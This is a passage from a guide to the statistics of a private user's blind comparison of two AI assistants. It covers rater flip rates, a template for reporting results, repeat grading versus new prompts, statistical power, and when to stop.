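The correction makes the error worse. This user would repeat 67% of their choices, close to the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and so would estimate a flip rate of about 0.20. Correcting for that rate raises A's estimated win rate from 58% to 63%, although the true figure is 47%. The user therefore can't conclude from retest agreement near 68% that the correction is safe.

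For expected utility, the mistaken win rate does little harm in this example. A's average lead is:

(24 × 3 − 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.57 points

A has 24 more clear wins than B, and B has 30 more close wins than A. A is the better choice if the user wants the most value from their answers, yet the accurate 47% favors B and the 58% favors A. Flips on close calls reduce the influence of pairs that matter little, somewhat as averaging scores does. This benefit is luck and doesn't justify trusting noisy choices, since the user can't count on the flip rate falling as the stakes rise. They might flip often on contract summaries because the text is hard to follow, even when a missed clause would be expensive.

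The user could in principle correct clear and close pairs separately, but the corrected win rate on close pairs would be too imprecise to use. With a flip rate of 0.40, the correction multiplies every chance error by five, so the standard error of the win rate on 60 close pairs rises from about 6 percentage points to 32. Scores avoid this problem because rater noise on a close pair adds to the spread of the differences without favoring either assistant. To decide which assistant is more valuable, the user should therefore rely on the average paired difference and report the win rate beside it.

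### A template for reporting the result

For comparisons of two models, Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the models' scores. Fiedler adds that a report should state what kinds of randomness the interval covers, and should make a weaker claim if there are signs that the grader is unreliable. A private user also needs to record how they graded, because nobody else can reconstruct it later. This is a completed example for the comparison in which A leads by 0.9 points:

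| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which assistant is more useful for my office letters? |
| Assistants | Names and versions of A and B, collection date, memory off |
| Prompts | 30, each from a different job in the past two months |
| Scale | 0 to 10; one point is about two minutes saved |
| Grading | Names hidden, both answers together, three evenings |
| Average lead | A by 0.9 points; standard error 0.38 |
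| 95% interval | 0.13 to 1.67 points |
| Correlation of scores | 0.56 |
| The interval covers | New prompts of the same kind, new answers, rater noise |
| The interval leaves out | Bias, and changes in my work or the assistants |
| Choices | A 17, B 10, no preference 3; not corrected for flips |
| Rater noise | 1.0 point (0.8 to 1.5), from 20 answers scored twice |
| Repeated choices | Same answer in 7 of 10 pairs |
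| Guesses | 18 of 30 right |
| Tipping point | 0.13 points of bias in A's favor |
| Changes to the plan | None |

The user should fill in the first five rows before opening the key, so they can't choose the question to fit the answer. The last row is for departures, such as a dropped prompt or a changed criterion, and the reason for each.

The user can then state the result in the units they care about, which is that A saves about 1.8 minutes more per letter than B, with a 95% interval from about 16 seconds to 3.3 minutes. Because the tipping point is low, the conclusion should be cautious, such as "A is probably better for my letters, but a slight bias toward A could explain the clear result."

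## Deciding between repeat grades and new prompts

A user whose interval is still too wide can grade the same pairs again or collect new prompts. Both take time, so the user's time is the budget. If the user grades every pair k times and averages the results, only the part of the variance that comes from rater noise shrinks:

variance of the average lead = (T + 2σ²/k) / n

Adding prompts shrinks the whole expression, because every term is divided by n. But the user also has to find each new prompt, send it to both assistants and code the answers.

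### The best number of gradings per pair

Suppose a new prompt takes c minutes to prepare and g minutes to grade once, counting both answers. In B minutes the user can get through n = B/(c + kg) prompts, so:

variance = (T + 2σ²/k) × (c + kg) / B

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on k. One is T × g × k, which grows because extra gradings leave time for fewer prompts. The other is 2σ² × c/k, which falls because averaging removes noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

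best k = √(2σ² × c / (T × g))

Take T = 2.25 and σ = 1 as before, with ten minutes to prepare a prompt and three to grade a pair of short answers. Then k = √(2 × 10 / (2.25 × 3)), or about 1.7. Nobody can grade a pair 1.7 times, so the user compares whole numbers for a budget of 260 minutes:

| Gradings per pair | Prompts | Minutes used | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 260 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
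| 2 | 16 | 256 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 13 | 247 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 250 | 0.51 | 1.16 |

Grading everything twice gives a slightly smaller standard error, but the interval is no narrower because having fewer prompts requires a slightly larger multiplier. A second grading improves precision as much as adding 31% more prompts would, and it takes 23% more time, so the choice makes little difference. Plans close to the best one often do almost as well. In a medical example in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021), taking four measurements per patient is the cheapest plan, but taking three costs only 3% more.

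The best k falls to 1.2 if a pair takes six minutes to grade. If the prompts are already in a list and take two minutes each, the formula gives 0.8, which *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a university lecture, says to round up to 1. But for an erratic grader with rater noise of 2 points, the best k is 3.4, and grading each pair three times cuts the standard error by about 16%.

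*Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* (Mathiassen and Bolin, 2011) covers 225 combinations of costs and variances for studies that measure people's exposure to hazards or strain. In many of them, the best plan was to measure as many people as the budget allowed, once each. Repeat measurements were worthwhile when recruiting people was expensive and they differed little from one another. For a private user, repeat grades would be worthwhile when prompts are hard to find and A's lead is about the same on all of them.

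*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) also found a lower standard error with more questions than with more answers per question, when both plans used the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The study compared two ways for a model to search for documents before answering a question, and each plan used about 34 million tokens. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions and one answer from each set of documents, and 1.54 points with 174 questions and five answers from each set. When the budget was counted in money instead of tokens, it was no longer clear which plan was better, so it matters which resource is scarce.

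Ning and colleagues also made the model more consistent by removing most of the randomness from its word choice. This cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but hardly changed the standard error. Greater consistency would reduce the standard error more for a human grader if rater noise made up nearly half the variance, as in the running example.

A user can also get more from an old prompt by asking both assistants to answer it again and grading the new answers. This averages out randomness in both the assistants and the grader, whereas regrading the old answers averages out only the grader's. In the same experiment, though, 446 questions with two searches each gave a standard error 12.6% lower than 298 questions with three.

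The user may run out of real prompts. Messing simulated this with a fixed set of exam questions. Once a plan had used every question, its error stopped falling, but varying the wording of the instructions eventually halved the error. Someone with only 15 real tasks would likewise do better to collect new answers or regrade existing ones before inventing tasks they will never have.

Even when new prompts are the better use of time, the user needs some hidden repeats to measure rater noise, and replacing a few prompts with repeats barely changes the standard error. For example, grading 18 prompts instead of 20 and repeating ten of the pairs takes 264 minutes. If the user averages each repeat with the first grade, the standard error is 0.45, about the same as for 20 prompts graded once.

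### Why averaging your own grades gains less

The formula assumes that the errors in repeated gradings are independent. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, tested how much people gain by averaging their own guesses. They asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people made it immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed one. The errors here are mean squared errors:

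| Experiment | Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediately | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | After 3 weeks | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediately | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | After 3 weeks | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error, but by much less than the 50% expected if their errors were independent, unbiased and equal in size. The benefit of waiting between guesses is less certain, because in the second experiment averaging improved on the first guess by about as much without a delay.

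A person's errors are correlated because the same mistaken belief affects every guess. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) studied 1.2 million guesses about the number of objects in a giant champagne glass at Dutch casinos. Someone who misjudged the depth of the glass would presumably misjudge it again the next week. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. The variance of lasting personal bias was about twice that of the random noise in each person's guesses.

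These experiments compare guesses with a known fact, while a private user is estimating their own settled grade. Their lasting preference for short letters is part of that grade, so it is not an error that averaging ought to remove. The errors can still be correlated, because the user may remember the first grade or be in the same mood for both. A'Hern's formula for correlated measurements gives the noise that remains:

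noise variance in the average difference = 2σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) / k

With two gradings and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.5 instead of 1.0. The standard error for 16 prompts graded twice rises from 0.45 to 0.48, so 20 prompts graded once become the better choice.

Judging whether two photographs show the same person is more like grading than answering trivia questions is. In the second experiment of *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, averaging a person's own decisions improved accuracy by 2.3% with two rounds and 4.8% with three. Their responses in the last two rounds correlated at about 0.7. Spacing the rounds further apart did not significantly change the gain.

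### Splitting the variation by source

Educational testers plan such trade-offs with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the students, the tasks, the raters and their combinations. They first run a study to estimate the size of each part, then use the estimates to predict how reliable the average score would be with other numbers of tasks and raters. Reliability is expressed as a coefficient from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between students.

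Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied generalizability theory to a Chinese exam in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies, and two trained people scored all 120 texts. To reach a coefficient of 0.8, one rater would need four tasks of each type, while two raters would need two of each. Both plans require the same number of readings, and a third rater would add little.

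For the emails, the variance from students doing better on one task than another was 0.297, while the variance from raters favoring different students was only 0.054. Putting the study's estimates into the formula shows what this means for four readings of one student's work:

| Plan | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Four emails, one rater | 0.77 |
| One email, four raters | 0.60 |

Extra raters can't show how the student would have done on another email. In a private comparison, the assistants correspond to the students and the prompts to the tasks, so the same reasoning favors new prompts. Regrading probably removes even less error than adding a rater would, because the user's tastes stay mostly the same, while a second rater's would differ.

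*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses invented data to show why repeating a measurement under identical conditions is inefficient. Having one AI judge score each text five times raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four scores from two judges, each using two wordings of the instructions, raise it to 0.88. A user can't become a second judge, but can at least repeat the grading on another day, after reading different answers.

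### How many choices a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it will show a clear winner when one assistant really is better by a given amount. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose the user's settled preference is for A on 70% of prompts. With no flips, the user needs about 47 pairs for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold. With a flip rate of 0.20, they need about 134:

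| Flip rate (ε) | True win rate 60% | True win rate 70% | True win rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 47 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 305 | 75 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 543 | 134 | 59 |
| 0.30 | 1,225 | 305 | 134 |

By the win-rate equation, flips at a rate of 0.20 pull a 70% win rate down to 62%, so its distance from 50% shrinks from 20 points to 12. The number of pairs grows with the inverse square of that distance, which gives an approximate factor:

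extra pairs needed = 1 / (1 − 2ε)² = 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 times as many

With a fixed number of prompts, the user loses power instead. For 40 prompts and a true win rate of 70%, power falls from about 70% without flips to about 30% with them. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes the same loss in a trial with 2,512 patients. With perfect records, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. If a program misread 20% of the records of each kind, the smallest detectable difference would grow but stay under 10 points. Dividing 5.4 by 1 − 2ε, with ε = 0.2, gives 9.0.

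Random flips therefore make the user more likely to miss a real winner. When the assistants are equally good, flips don't make a false winner more likely, at least in the simple case where the user doesn't flip mainly on close calls or in one assistant's favor. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the same point about similar errors in epidemiology.

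The table counts only pairs with a preference. If a quarter of prompts end in ties, the user needs about 179 prompts to get 134 such pairs.

Repeats look more useful for choices than for scores. If the user compares each pair three times and keeps the majority verdict, a flip rate of 0.20 falls to about 0.10, and the user needs 76 pairs instead of 134. By the earlier time estimates, this takes 24 hours instead of 29. But if most flips occur on pairs where the user has no real preference, the saving disappears, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

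A'Hern suggests aiming for a standard error of about a third of the difference the user wants to detect, which gives roughly 85% power. To detect a lead of 1.0 point, the user in the running example needs a standard error of 0.33, which takes about 38 prompts if they use the scores themselves. They would need about 60 if they recorded only which answer scored higher.

### When to stop

The interval is narrow enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose A costs $20 a month more than B, and the user writes 60 letters a month and values their time at $30 an hour. One point saves two minutes per letter, worth $1, so A must lead by at least 0.33 points to justify its price. The earlier interval of 0.13 to 1.67 points shows that A is better, but it includes values below 0.33, so A may not be worth the extra money. An interval of 0.5 to 1.3 points would show that it is.

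The user can also stop when the assistants are so close that the choice hardly matters. Suppose they cost the same, and after 30 prompts A leads by 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.38. If the possible true leads follow a bell curve around 0.1, B has a 40% chance of being better, and its average lead in those cases is 0.27 points. By choosing A, the user loses an expected 0.11 points per letter, or about 13 minutes a month. Even a perfect comparison could save them no more than that. Another 20 prompts would take 260 minutes, so the user would need at least 20 months to recover the time, and the companies may replace both models before then.

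Stopping as soon as a favorite leads biases the result. If assistants A and B are equally good and a user who favors A checks the tally after every prompt, A will be ahead at some point in the first 40 prompts 87% of the time, and the user who stops then will find that A won. Stopping when the interval reaches a chosen width is much safer, because the width depends little on which assistant is ahead.

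Regrading only the pairs that the favorite lost has a similar effect. If the two assistants are equally good and the flip rate is 0.20, replacing those verdicts with the second ones raises A's expected win rate from 50% to 66%. Picking the repeats at random prevents this.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of prompts in advance and calculate the result once, as Steegen and colleagues did after planning for at least 439 people in their immediate group. A grader can check after every choice by using a wider interval. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) describes a rule that stops a crowdsourced test when a winner is clear within a chosen tolerance or the number of comparisons reaches a preset maximum. After 40 choices, an interval based on its 5% error limit extends 38 percentage points either side of the win rate,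 compared with about 15 for a single check at the end.

One planned check halfway carries a much smaller penalty. A'Hern notes that such checks use up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms, so the user could allot 1% to the halfway check and 4% to the final one. They would stop early only if a 99% interval excluded zero, and otherwise finish and use a 96% interval. A colleague who holds the key should do the halfway calculation and tell the user only whether to continue.
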